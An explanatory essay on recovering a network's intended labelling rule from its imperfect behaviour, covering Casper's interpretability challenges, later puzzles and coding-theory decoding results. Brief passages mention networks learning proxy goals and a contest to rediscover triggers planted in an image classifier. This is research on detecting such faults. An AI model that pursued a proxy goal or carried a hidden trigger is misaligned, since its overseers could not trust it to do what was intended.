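# Recovering an intended rule from a model that only approximately learned it

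## The problem and the terms needed

A neural network is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following instructions written by a programmer. If the examples follow a rule, the network usually learns only an approximation of it. Someone who has only the network may then want to recover the exact rule from it. Computer scientists have tried to extract rules from trained networks since the late 1980s, according to the survey *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023). The problem also matters in AI safety, where a system may have learned a goal imperfectly.

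Suppose someone trains a network to accept or reject the whole numbers from 1 to 100, and every training label follows the rule "divisible by 7". The trained network gets 98 of the 100 right, but it rejects 91, which is 7 × 13, and accepts 50. Most readers who saw its answers would guess the rule at once, but "divisible by 7, except 91, plus 50" describes the network better because it matches every answer.

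The *target rule* is the rule that generated the training labels, here "divisible by 7". The *learned function* is the input-output behaviour the trained network actually has, mistakes included. *Accuracy* is how often a network, or a rule that someone proposes after studying it, agrees with the target rule. *Fidelity* is how often a proposed rule agrees with the network. The two measures come apart even here:

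| Proposed rule | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Divisible by 7 | 100% | 98% |
| Divisible by 7, except 91, plus 50 | 98% | 100% |
| Reject every number | 86% | 86% |

The last row shows that a high percentage can be misleading. Only 14 of the numbers are multiples of 7, so answering "no" for every number still scores 86%.

Both measures, fidelity and accuracy, go back to a 1995 taxonomy by Andrews and colleagues, which *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* (2019) adopts. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) notes that fidelity is suited to explaining a model and accuracy to predicting new cases. Someone looking for the target rule cares about accuracy but cannot compute it without already having that rule. They can compute fidelity, but maximizing it leads to the patched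 rule in the middle row.

*Exact recovery* means finding a rule that agrees with the target rule on every input, including untested ones. If the target rule is "divisible by 7", the rule "divisible by 7 and smaller than 1,000" scores 100% on the numbers from 1 to 100 but is still a different rule. Perfect measured fidelity is also limited to the inputs tested. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), two language models translated a network that plays the video game Breakout into ordinary Python code, and the code chose the same action as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. This doesn't show whether the code matches the network in other states, or whether the network plays as anyone wanted.

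### Three questions with different answers

Suppose the trainer in the example wanted to teach the counting game in which players call out at every multiple of 7 and every number containing the digit 7, but the labelling script checked only for divisibility by 7. The *intended rule*, the one the trainer wanted learned, accepts 17. The target rule and the learned function both reject it, and the learned function also gets 91 and 50 wrong. What the network computes, the rule that produced its training data, and what the trainer intended are therefore three different things. Someone who recovered the target rule perfectly would still be wrong about the trainer's intention on 16 of the 100 numbers. Studying the network could not reveal those 16, but knowing that people play this game might.

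Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, draw much the same distinction between what a designer wants, what the designer specifies and what the system does. Their real-world example is a résumé-screening tool at Amazon. The company wanted the tool to rate strong candidates highly, but trained it on the résumés of people hired in the past, and the tool learned to mark down résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". The fault was in the data, so learning the data's rule more accurately would not have improved the tool.

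What a model computes can differ from what is true of its data, as a medical experiment by Liu and Yang (2026) shows in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*. They trained models to predict how stroke patients would fare, then had OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra query the models and describe them. The descriptions were very faithful to the models, with formulas that reproduced their outputs with a mean R² of 0.976, where 1 would be a perfect match. Astra also collected 601 relationships that medical knowledge would not have predicted, all from the eight models without planted flaws. Only 11% of these held up in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% for randomly chosen pairs of variables. Most of the rest were probably noise that the models had learned and Astra had correctly reported.

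### Why training stops short of the rule

A network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its input is a list of numbers. Each unit in the first layer multiplies those numbers by its weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple curve. The next layer does the same with the first layer's outputs, and so on until a final number comes out, which the user reads as "accept" or "reject". The formula contains no explicit test for divisibility. With enough units, such a network can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes.

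Training sets the weights, starting from random values. Each step runs the network on some examples, computes a score for how wrong the answers are, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the score. Training repeats this step, often millions of times. The developer designs this procedure, which then finds the mechanism. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, notes that developers almost never understand the resulting mechanism.

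The procedure lowers the *average* error over the examples. Exact recovery is much stricter, because it requires the *largest* error over all possible inputs to be zero. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with pairs of 20-digit binary numbers and two candidate rules, "the left number is greater than the right" and "the left number is greater than or equal to the right". The rules disagree only on ties, and a random pair is a tie about once in a million. The paper's theorem implies that any learner given fewer than 2¹⁹ (524,288) random examples will fail to identify at least one of these two rules with a probability of at least one in four. A network could therefore have near-perfect accuracy and still have the wrong rule. The network would hardly be at fault, since the examples it saw usually fit both rules.

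The training method itself can also cause failures. György and colleagues describe a result by Van den Broeck, who set a network's weights by hand so that it solved a logic problem exactly. Further training on examples of that problem could destroy the exact solution. This can happen because training minimizes a score that is only a proxy for correctness, and the weights with the lowest score may not implement the exact rule.

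An average also depends on which inputs it covers. The *training distribution* is the process that supplies the training examples, along with how often it supplies each kind. An input is inside the distribution if that process could readily have produced it, even if it never did, and outside if it differs systematically from what the process supplies. If the divisibility network trained on a random half of the numbers from 1 to 100, the other half lies inside and 70,007 lies outside. Good test scores normally reflect performance only on inputs inside the distribution. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) write in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that, to do well on average, a model needs a function that is approximately correct over the part of the input space where most of the probability lies.

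"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. At least three rules fit these pictures: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons were smaller), or by position. The network did very well on new pictures of the same kind, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes were moved around, because it had learned position. A convolutional network, which applies the same small detectors all over the image, could not have taken that shortcut. A learner's tendency to generalize from limited data in one way rather than another is its *inductive bias*. An investigator who ignores it may wrongly assume that a network learned the rule a person would have learned.

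### What the investigator has, and what reasoning adds

At a minimum, an investigator may have a fixed list of inputs with the network's outputs. It is better to be able to choose any input and see the output. The next level of access adds the weights, and the one after that adds the training history, meaning saved copies of the network from different points in training, the settings and perhaps the training data. The usual labels for these levels are inconsistent. "Grey-box" access covers a model's internal activations in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), but in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) it covers logs and prompts without the internals. It is safer to list what the investigator has. Someone who has the training data, for instance, can look for the target rule there and hardly needs the network.

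Learning theory calls a free query a *membership query*, which tests whether a given input satisfies the target rule. An *equivalence query* tests whether a whole proposed rule is correct and returns a counterexample if it is not. *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026) notes that finitely many membership answers generally do not determine the full target. But they can decide between two known candidates. For example, a single input in which the compared values are equal would distinguish "greater than" from "greater than or equal".

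In the theory, queries go to an oracle that answers according to the target rule, but the investigator queries the trained network. If no ties came up in training, the network's answer on ties reflects its inductive bias and is weak evidence about the target rule.

Whether access to a network's weights adds much to free queries depends on the question. Liu and Yang let Astra see the weights of two of their networks, and the R² of its descriptions rose only from 0.947 to 0.951. Their earlier study of simulated networks, *Computation, not weight access* (2026), had also suggested that weights add little. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, varied access, the number of queries and the computing power of the analysis together. More queries and more computing power helped more than access to internals in estimating how differently a classifier treats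 two groups of people. Access to internals was decisive for catching a developer who passes off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another. These results all concern the network itself, so they are not yet evidence that queries suffice to recover the rule it was meant to copy.

An investigator needs more than the network itself to recover the target rule. One requirement is a *hypothesis class*, the set of rules considered possible before looking at the network. Another is a *simplicity prior*, a preference for rules with short descriptions. Its purest form is Solomonoff induction, a scheme from the 1960s that considers every possible program and gives longer programs lower starting weights. No computer can carry it out in full, so practical methods search a narrower class. Knowledge of the domain also helps. If the labels are on whole numbers, for example, an investigator would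 consider rules about divisibility, digits or primes long before an arbitrary list.

The investigator also needs an *error model*, an assumption about how a learner departs from its rule. In the divisibility example, the conclusion depends heavily on this assumption. There are 14 × 86 = 1,204 ways to drop one multiple of 7 and add one other number. If the trainer used a rule with two such exceptions and the network copied it perfectly, the chance that the exceptions were 91 and 50 is 1 in 1,204, assuming no pair is favoured. If the trainer used the plain rule and the network made one random mistake in each direction, the chance that the mistakes fell on 91 and 50 is also 1 in 1,204. These chances cancel when the two explanations are compared, so the answer depends on whether trainers choose rules with two arbitrary exceptions more often than networks make two mistakes, and almost anyone would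 say they do not.

That judgement is sound for divisibility but not for English verbs. A network that turns "jump" into "jumped" and "go" into "went" seems to follow a rule with errors, but an investigator who corrected "went" to "goed" would move away from the intended rule. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) uses this verb example. In its mathematical model, most labels follow a rule and a fraction ε are random "facts" that the learner should memorise. The training data would look the same if every label followed the rule and was then flipped with probability ε/2, so an investigator can't tell from the data alone whether an odd label is a fact or an error.

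### Rule plus noise, or no rule at all

Researchers hold two opposed views of what a trained network has learned. One is that it has learned the rule plus some noise, so recovering the rule means removing the noise. Furman argues for this view at length in the 2026 essay *deep learning as program synthesis*, proposing that training amounts to a search for simple programs that explain the data. The main example is a small network that learns to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 113. Trained on about 30% of the possible pairs, it first memorises them and does no better than chance on the rest. Much later in training, its accuracy on the unseen pairs jumps to nearly perfect. Researchers who examined the inner workings of such a network found that it represented the numbers as points on a circle and added them as angles, which is a valid method for this task. Furman concedes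 that results this clean are very rare and could be a strange edge case.

The other expectation is that networks interpolate, filling in answers between nearby examples without learning any rule. Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) defend this view of both brains and artificial networks in *Direct-fit to nature*. They use the example of noisy points along a parabola. A model that has found the formula, with its three coefficients, predicts well anywhere. A large network that has only fitted the points predicts well within their range, which they call the interpolation zone, and badly outside it. With enough examples, the zone can cover nearly everything anyone will ask about, and within it the two models make similar predictions.

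The remainder task counts against the strongest form of this second view, since a table of memorised pairs gives no answer for a new pair. But plenty of evidence falls between the two views. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found that several language models of the time did arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as a number falling within a certain range, and that together usually produce the right answer. Deleting noise from such a model would not leave the rules of addition. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026) reports that early in training on an algorithmic task, a network's fit to its examples was roughly the sum of what a transferable rule and plain memorisation would each contribute, so a single network can evidently do both.

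The two expectations differ most about inputs outside the training distribution, where a learned rule should keep working and an interpolation should fail. They differ less about whether the rule can be recovered, since people have often found rules using tables of noisy measurements, which contain no rule themselves. If networks only interpolate, an investigator may still recover the target rule from a network's answers, but the rule will have come from the investigator's hypothesis class, and the network will have supplied only slightly faulty data. Published puzzles test this directly by requiring solvers to name the secret labelling rule behind a trained network. The stakes are higher when the network has learned a proxy goal, which fits the training situations as well as the intended goal does but differs from it elsewhere. Google DeepMind (2022) warns that this can happen even when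 the trainer specified the goal correctly.

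## Two networks trained on secret labelling rules

In February 2023 Stephen Casper, an MIT researcher, published two small trained networks and challenged readers to find the secret rules behind their training labels. *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* (2023) explains that mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks work internally, had mostly examined models and tasks that researchers picked because they looked tractable, so the challenges gave solvers no choice of either. Solvers had to supply pseudocode, an informal program that people can read. Casper intended that neither network would match its rule perfectly, because the networks engineers work with rarely learn a neat, exact solution.

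Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn worked on both puzzles together, spending about 24 working hours on each. They found the rule behind the image classifier but not the one behind the network that labelled pairs of numbers.

### The image classifier

The images were handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection. Casper chose one image, a 1, and measured how far every other image was from it using the L1 distance, which adds up the pixel-by-pixel differences in brightness. Images at a small or large distance got the label 1, and images at a medium distance got 0. The trained network agreed with this rule on 95.58% of test images.

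Heimersheim and Hobbhahn looked at the network's last hidden layer, which has 200 neurons. They generated pictures that strongly activated each neuron, and found 48 neurons that responded to something like a handwritten 1 and 31 that responded to its photographic negative. The other 121 had no effect. The network's output was 1 if either group fired strongly enough, and 0 otherwise.

"Resembles a 1 or the negative of a 1" is not yet the rule, because it leaves open which 1. Casper had published the reference image as a hint. When the solvers plotted the layer's response to every image, the points formed a V, and the hint image lay at the far end of one arm. Its negative matched the direction of the other arm. By trial and error they arrived at a formula: multiply each pixel *x* of an image by *c* − ½, where *c* is the same pixel in the hint image, add up the products, and answer 0 if the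 total falls in a middle band. This looks different from Casper's rule but is almost equivalent. Wherever the hint image is pure black or white, so that *c* is 0 or 1,

|*x* − *c*| = *c* − 2*x*(*c* − ½),

which makes the L1 distance a constant minus twice the solvers' total. Only grey pixels in the hint image make the two rules differ.

The formula agreed with the network on 96.2% of images. The solvers could accept it despite the mismatch of nearly 4% because they knew from another hint that the network was wrong on about 4.4% of test images. Outside a puzzle, investigators seldom know the network's error rate.

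Casper called the result a clear win for mechanistic interpretability but regretted publishing the reference image, because it let one person find the rule by playing with the model without looking inside it. Casper was confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have solved the puzzle without the image. That is plausible because the image was the most extreme point on its arm, so they might have picked it out themselves. But nobody tested this, so the puzzle is only modest evidence that studying the internals was necessary.

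### The labelling function for pairs of numbers

The other network was a one-layer transformer, a small version of the design behind language models. It took two whole numbers from 0 to 112, *x* and *y*, and answered 0 or 1. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 such pairs, and Casper trained it on half of them. The labelling function, which Casper published afterwards, keeps a score that starts at zero:

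1. Add 3 if *x*² is less than 200√*y*.
2. Subtract 2 if *y*² is less than 600√*x*.
3. Calculate *x* to the power 1.5, drop the fraction, take the remainder after division by 8 and subtract 5. Add the result, which lies between −5 and 2, to the score.
4. If *x* + *y* is less than 133 and the score is below −3, add 5.5.
5. Answer 0 if the score is negative and 1 otherwise.

If *x* = 30 and *y* = 40, step 1 adds 3, because 900 is less than 1,265. Step 2 subtracts 2, because 1,600 is less than 3,286. In step 3, 30 to the power 1.5 is about 164.3, and 164 leaves a remainder of 4, so the score falls by 1. The final score is 0 and the label is 1. If *y* is 10 instead, step 1 adds nothing, the score ends at −3 and the label is 0.

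On a grid with a row for each *x* and a column for each *y*, steps 1 and 2 produce curved boundaries, and step 4 produces a straight diagonal one. Step 3 depends only on *x*, so it produces horizontal bars, which are irregularly spaced.

The network labelled 98.6% of all pairs correctly and got about 180 wrong. Casper had also published a picture of the correct labels for every pair, so these mistakes were not the obstacle to finding the rule. In the strict sense of exact recovery, that picture was already a complete rule for numbers up to 112, but the solvers lacked the short program that generates the labels.

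No one could have recovered Casper's code word for word, because even a perfect grid is only enough to find an equivalent program. The 5.5 in step 4 could be any number from 5 up to, but not including, 6 without changing any label. In step 3, remainders of 5 and 6 always lead to the same labels as each other, and so do remainders of 2 and 3.

### Two filters and an AND

The transformer stores a list of 128 numbers for each possible input number. Its attention mechanism blends the lists for *x* and *y*, in proportions that can vary from pair to pair. A layer of 1,024 neurons then processes the blend before the network produces its output.

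Heimersheim and Hobbhahn first fixed the proportions at their averages. The network still gave the same answer for 92.9% of pairs, so their variation mattered fairly little. This also made the network much simpler, because the blend became a plain sum of one contribution from *x* and one from *y*.

They then found that two directions in the 128-dimensional space carried nearly all the information needed for the answer. In each direction, *x* contributes one number and *y* contributes another, and the pair passes if the sum is on the correct side of a threshold. They called these two tests filters. The network answers 1 when a pair passes both, and the neuron layer mostly computes this AND. The whole description consists of four lists, each with about one entry per possible input number. It reproduced 97.9% of the fixed-attention network's answers and 91.5% of the full network's, but the solvers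 saw no equation in the lists.

They tested the explanation with causal scrubbing, which replaces values inside a network with values from other inputs, choosing only replacements that should make no difference if the explanation is right. For example, if a pair fails one filter, whether it passes the other should not matter. The table gives the share of answers that still matched the original network's.

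| Values replaced | Full network | Attention fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Everything outside the two directions | 97.1% | 91.2% |
| Also values on the same side of a threshold | 94.1% | 89.1% |
| Also values that the AND makes irrelevant | 94.1% | 88.8% |

With attention fixed, the best possible score was 92.9%. That is a good score for an explanation of how the network gets most of its answers. But the explanation can't account for the network's mistakes, because the explanation misses about 750 answers and the network made only about 180 errors.

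The solvers concluded that the network had memorised its training pairs in compressed form and filled in the others by interpolation. They argued that nobody could feasibly recover the labelling function from the weights, because the network had never learned it. Casper accepted the argument and declared the puzzle solved, "just with an asterisk". The argument is convincing about the weights, but finding the program from the grid of labels is a separate task. Whether that can be done depends on how long the program is compared with the amount of data.

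### Row patterns, and where the mistakes fell

*Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)*, a later reanalysis of the same network, found more order in it. Its author already knew the labelling function and used it throughout, drawing the true boundaries over plots of the neurons and sorting the rows by their true labels. The reanalysis therefore interprets the network in light of the rule and does not show that someone could have found the rule this way.

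In the correct grid, each row has a single label, switches once, or switches twice. Since a row can start with either label, there are six patterns. For instance, row 30 switches from 0 to 1 between *y* = 20 and *y* = 21, and row 111 is 0 all the way across. A procedure that stores each row's pattern and switch points gets every label right.

The reanalysis identified neurons that could build such patterns. One pushes whole rows towards 1, another pushes the right-hand part of a row towards 1, and two more push the left-hand or right-hand part towards 0. The sum of these four neurons, with the other 1,020 turned off, matched the network's answer on 98.7% of pairs. The author selected the four deliberately, and they did badly on rows with two switches.

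Casper had noticed that the network seemed to make mistakes only near the curved boundaries and learned the irregular horizontal bars very well. Casper considered the reason an open question. *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)* adds that the network never made a mistake on rows with a single label, made some on rows where the label switched once, and tended to make more where it switched twice. It also offers a partial explanation. A simple classifier could work out *x* every time from the blend that attention produces, but *y* only 78% of the time. The network apparently had exact information about an input's row but imprecise information about its position within that row.

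The training data probably contributed as well. Each value of *x* appeared in about 56 training pairs, enough to memorise a row's general pattern without learning anything about powers or remainders. Only the training pairs closest to a switch show where it happens. Because a random half of the pairs is missing, two unseen pairs lie, on average, between the nearest training examples on either side of a switch. Someone who knew the curve could label those two correctly, but a network that has learned each row separately has to guess. This makes the rule harder to recover, because the network did best on the bars, whose formula is very hard to guess, and worst on the curves, which a person might recognise from a plot.

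### Whether the network had learned a program

Casper saw the number-pair network as a counterexample to the "harmful notion" that networks are fundamentally inducing programs. If networks mostly interpolate, researchers who look for a neat algorithm inside them will usually not find one. Casper thought the result also weakened the case for "microscope AI", the idea of learning about the world by studying a model trained on data about it, because researchers might understand a model very well and still not learn about the world from it.

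Heimersheim and Hobbhahn did not think that failing to find the original function was a loss for the field. They mainly wanted to know what the model was doing, and they had worked out most of that. They did not expect the function to improve their predictions of the model's behaviour. But Casper had asked for the target rule, and a faithful description of four lookup lists contains little information about it.

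The reanalysis disputed that the network had to either interpolate or follow an algorithm. The network might do both, following a coherent procedure based on row patterns and interpolating only to place the cutoffs. The author suspected that more training would make the cutoffs smoother, but had not tried it. As a partial check, the author set the weights of a similar transformer by hand, using row patterns, and it reproduced the labelling function perfectly. This shows that such a network can carry out the procedure but, as the author acknowledged, does not prove that the trained one does.

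The two analyses differ less about recovery than they seem to. Neither found the power of 1.5 or the division by 8 in the network, and a pattern with cutoffs for each of 113 rows is still a compressed table. Casper was right about this network, but one arbitrary rule is not enough to support the wider conclusion about networks in general, especially as the remainder network did learn an exact method.

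### Later puzzles

Most later puzzles give solvers the rule and leave them to work out only how the network carries it out. McDougall's *Monthly Algorithmic Problems in Mech Interp* (2023) named the task, such as sorting a list, in each problem's title. That series inspired Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*, which appeared monthly in spring 2026. The April puzzle, *Max of List*, used networks that find the largest number in a list, and the May puzzle, *Count Unique Tokens*, used a network that counts the different symbols in a sequence of ten. All of these networks were 100% accurate, so solvers had no errors to account for.

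*Bau Lab May Mech Interp Puzzle*, one solver's account of the May puzzle, shows that a perfectly accurate network can have a strange mechanism. The rule counts distinct symbols and treats all ten alike, but the network splits them into four groups. One component detects only "b" and another only "f". A third counts "a", "d", "g" and "h" from traces they leave later in the sequence, and a fourth counts the remaining four by weakening a signal that otherwise keeps the answer low. Disabling a component cut accuracy to 0% on sequences with symbols from its group and left it at 100% on sequences without them. Someone who saw only these components might take a while to realise that the network counts distinct symbols, but a few test inputs would make it obvious.

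*AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), also states the tasks, but includes networks that perform them imperfectly. One network with 10 weights has to find the second-largest of two numbers, which is the smaller one. In the cases that matter, it compares *a*₀*x*₀ with *a*₁*x*₁, where *a*₀ and *a*₁ should be equal but differ by around one part in 2,048, so it makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries. ARC recovered the exact rule by rounding the weights to 1s and −1s, which gave a network that is always right.

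Even with the rule known in advance, this became harder very quickly as the networks grew. For a 32-weight network that handles three numbers with 98.5% accuracy, ARC used its analysis to build an improved version that reached 99.99%. For a 432-weight network that handles ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy, ARC worked out what some of the neurons do, such as tracking the largest number so far, and built a larger network by hand that reached 99%, but could not explain most of the original's neurons. In August, Hilton (2026) still described such models as "remarkably challenging to fully interpret" in *Miniature mathematical mysteries*.

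Some contests did keep part of the behaviour secret. Acelas, in *Capture the flag mechanistic interpretability challenges*, trained a network to copy every other item in a list unless the input fitted one of five hidden patterns, together covering less than 0.001% of possible inputs. Entrants had to label new inputs for each pattern, so an automatic score could measure how well they had generalised. Acelas had made only preliminary attempts at the problem and warned that it might be intractable with the tools of the time. Casper's follow-up competition, described in MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, asked entrants to rediscover triggers planted in an image classifier. It had four successful entries by March 2024, one of which set a new record, though a trigger is much simpler than a whole labelling program.

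Jane Street's *Can you reverse engineer our neural network* describes a puzzle the trading firm published in 2025, in which a solver did recover the secret rule. The firm released all the weights of a network that output 0 for almost every input. Engineers had built the network by hand, so it contained an actual algorithm. A student named Alex spent days simplifying it and running automatic solvers on it, without success. Alex then thought about what a puzzle designer would choose and guessed a hash function, which scrambles text in a way that is very hard to reverse. The pattern of layer widths repeated 32 times, which suited several common hash functions, so Alex compared their outputs with the network's internal values and found that MD5 matched. Alex was choosing from a short list of famous functions, and no such list would have included Casper's labelling function.

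Knowing the rule also let Alex find a bug in the network, which computed MD5 incorrectly for inputs longer than 32 characters. Alex traced the bug to the way the first seven layers stored the input's length and wrote to Jane Street, which replied that it was unintentional.

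## When an approximate copy determines the exact rule

Alex could identify MD5 in Jane Street's network despite the bug because other well-known hash functions give different outputs from MD5 for practically every input, so an imperfect copy of MD5 does not resemble them. In general, whether an imperfect copy reveals the exact rule depends on how often the copy is wrong and how often the target rule and its closest rival give different outputs.

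Suppose that any two rules in the hypothesis class disagree on at least a fraction *d* of inputs, and that a network disagrees with the target rule on a fraction *e* < *d*/2. Any other rule in the class differs from the target on at least *d* of inputs, and the network matches the target on all but *e* of them. The network therefore disagrees with the other rule on at least *d* − *e* of inputs, which is more than *d*/2 and so more than *e*. This makes the target the only rule nearest to the network.

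An investigator can use this without knowing *e*. If a rule in the class disagrees with the network on less than *d*/2 of inputs, it is the target rule, provided that the target is in the class and the network is wrong on at most *d*/2 of inputs.

No guarantee that covers every arrangement of mistakes can do better. When two rules disagree on exactly *d* inputs, a network could match one rule on half of those inputs and the other rule on the rest, leaving it equally near to both. Trevisan (2004), in *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity*, gives the same limit for error-correcting codes, which let a receiver recover a message after noise has corrupted part of it. Si and Zhang (2026), in *Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example*, derive it for programs inferred from examples. They add that if the same faulty examples could have come from either of two programs,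 a deterministic method must return the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one.

### How far apart the rules are

The condition allows a lot of error for some classes of rules and is useless for others. A linear function over bits uses a fixed set of positions in a string of 0s and 1s, and outputs 1 if an odd number of those positions contain a 1. Any two different linear functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, because at least one position is used by only one of them. Flipping the bit there changes that function's output but not the other's, so the inputs form pairs in which the functions agree on one input and disagree on the other.

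Two different linear functions of 20 bits disagree on half of the strings, so *d* is one half and any error rate below one quarter suffices. There are about a million such functions, but a network that is wrong on 24% of the strings is still closer to the correct one than to any other. Trevisan explains that for large classes of yes-or-no rules, one quarter is the best possible limit. The limit can be higher for rules with more possible outputs. If the outputs are remainders after division by 113, two different linear functions disagree on 112/113 of inputs, so any error rate below about 49.6% suffices.

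Thresholds on the whole numbers from 0 to 99 are at the other extreme. "Below 50" and "below 51" differ only on the number 50, so *d* is 1/100. The condition then requires an error rate below 1/200, which on 100 inputs means no mistakes. A network trained on "below 51" that gets only the number 50 wrong computes "below 50" perfectly, so nothing in its behaviour would reveal the mistake. But if the network gets only the number 3 wrong, the target rule is still the nearest, because the network disagrees with "below 51" once and with every other threshold at least twice.

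Whether an approximate copy determines the target rule depends on the distance between that rule and its closest alternative, which may be larger than the smallest distance between any two rules in the class. Among rules of the form "divisible by *k*", the closest alternative to "divisible by 7" on the numbers from 1 to 100 is "divisible by 14", which differs on the seven odd multiples of 7. The network that was wrong about 91 and 50 could have made one more mistake anywhere, and "divisible by 7" would still have been the nearest rule. But if the class also includes rules with arbitrary exceptions, the patched rule that copies both mistakes is nearer. The recovered rule therefore depends largely on which class the investigator chooses.

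### Correcting answers without knowing the rule

A unique nearest rule may still be hard to find. Comparing a network with a million linear functions is feasible, but for strings of 200 bits there are 2²⁰⁰ of them. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld found a way to avoid the search, which Warmbrand (2003) explains in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*. Let *f* be the target rule and *P* the function that the network computes. If *f* is linear, then *f*(*x* + *r*) = *f*(*x*) + *f*(*r*) for any two inputs, so the correct answer for *x* is also *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*). To correct the network's answer for *x*:

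1. Pick an input *r* at random.
2. Calculate *P*(*x* + *r*) − *P*(*r*).
3. Repeat with new values of *r* and take the most common result.

Suppose *P* is wrong on 1/8 of inputs. Since *r* and *x* + *r* are each equally likely to be any input, *P*(*r*) and *P*(*x* + *r*) are each wrong with probability 1/8. The chance that either is wrong is at most 1/4, so each vote is right at least 3/4 of the time. With 101 votes, the majority is wrong less than once in 100,000 tries.

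For example, suppose a network outputs remainders after division by 7 for numbers from 0 to 699, where sums wrap round to 0 after 699. It gives the wrong remainder for 91. If *r* is 40, the investigator asks for the remainders of 131 (91 + 40) and 40. Both are 5, so the difference is 0, the correct answer for 91. This would not work on a network that outputs only "divisible" or "not divisible", because knowing that two numbers are not divisible by 7 does not determine whether their difference is.

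Self-correction can also recover the whole rule. For a linear function of 20 bits, the investigator corrects the network's answers for the 20 strings that contain a single 1. Each corrected answer shows whether the rule uses the position of that 1. With 101 votes per string, this takes 4,040 queries and no search. The investigator must be able to query the network freely, because each vote uses its answers for both *r* and *x* + *r*. Finding a linear function of many bits from a fixed list of random strings with noisy answers is notoriously hard.

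The method extends beyond linear functions, but it then needs a more accurate network. To correct a product, Warmbrand splits both factors at random and adds the four smaller products, so the error rate must be at most 1/16 for each vote to be right 3/4 of the time. The version Trevisan describes for polynomials of degree *t* needs *t* + 1 answers for each vote.

All this assumes that the target rule has the right form. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld's tester partly checks this by measuring how often *P*(*x* + *y*) = *P*(*x*) + *P*(*y*) fails for random inputs, which an investigator can do without knowing any correct answers. But a network that always outputs 0 passes too, so their full tester for remainders also checks that adding 1 to the input adds 1 to the output. An investigator looking for the target rule can't use this second check, because it requires knowing which linear function the network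 should compute.

If the network is wrong on 40% of inputs, several linear functions may be about equally close to it. Using *P* twice in each vote also makes errors too likely, because the two chances of error add up. A method by Goldreich and Levin uses *P* only once per vote. It picks, say, ten random strings and tries every combination of guesses for the target rule's outputs on them. Linearity then gives the outputs for all 1,023 sums of those strings, and each sum can serve as *r*. When the guesses are right, each vote is right as often as the network is, and the majority usually gives the correct answer.

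The result is a list of every linear function that agrees with the network on more than a fraction ½ + ε of inputs. Trevisan gives a proven limit of 1/(4ε²) on the length of such a list, so at 60% agreement it has at most 25 entries. The network's behaviour may not be enough to choose among them, but a few correctly labelled inputs usually are. Any two entries disagree on half of all inputs, so ten random labelled inputs would eliminate all 24 wrong candidates in a 25-entry list at least 97% of the time.

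### Random mistakes and systematic ones

If a network's mistakes fall at random, an investigator can tolerate far more of them than the nearest-rule condition allows. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, analysed labels that chance flips independently, each with the same probability η below one half. A rule that differs from the target rule on a fraction *q* of inputs disagrees with a label in two situations: where the two rules differ and the label is correct, and where they agree and the label is wrong. Its expected rate of disagreement is

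*q*(1 − η) + (1 − *q*)η = η + *q*(1 − 2η).

The target rule has *q* equal to zero, so its disagreement rate is η, and every rival has a higher rate. Given enough examples, the rule with the fewest disagreements is very probably close to the target rule. It is exactly the target rule if the investigator collects enough examples to exclude the closest rival. The number of examples required grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules. The investigator doesn't need to know the error rate, since Angluin and Laird estimate it from the examples, assuming only that it is below one half.

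Suppose a rival rule differs from the target rule on 1,000 inputs and random noise flips 40% of the labels. The target should match about 600 of those 1,000 labels and the rival about 400, so the rival has a negligible chance of matching more of them. But if 501 mistakes all fell on those inputs, the rival would match more labels than the target, even if a million other labels were all correct. Angluin and Laird cite Kearns and Li's result that, when an adversary chooses the errors, learning fails for a very wide range of rules once the error rate reaches the inaccuracy allowed in the learned rule.

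Work on program synthesis shows how much a good error model can help. In *Inductive Program Synthesis over Noisy Data*, Handa and Rinard (2020) deleted one character from every output in small sets of text-editing examples, then searched for the shortest program among those that fitted best. When their measure of fit allowed for exactly one missing character, the search found a correct program for all 16 tasks, although every example was wrong. With a general measure of spelling differences, it succeeded on 8, and most of the other tasks needed two correct examples. A program counted as correct if it matched all the original examples, which is a weaker standard than exact recovery.

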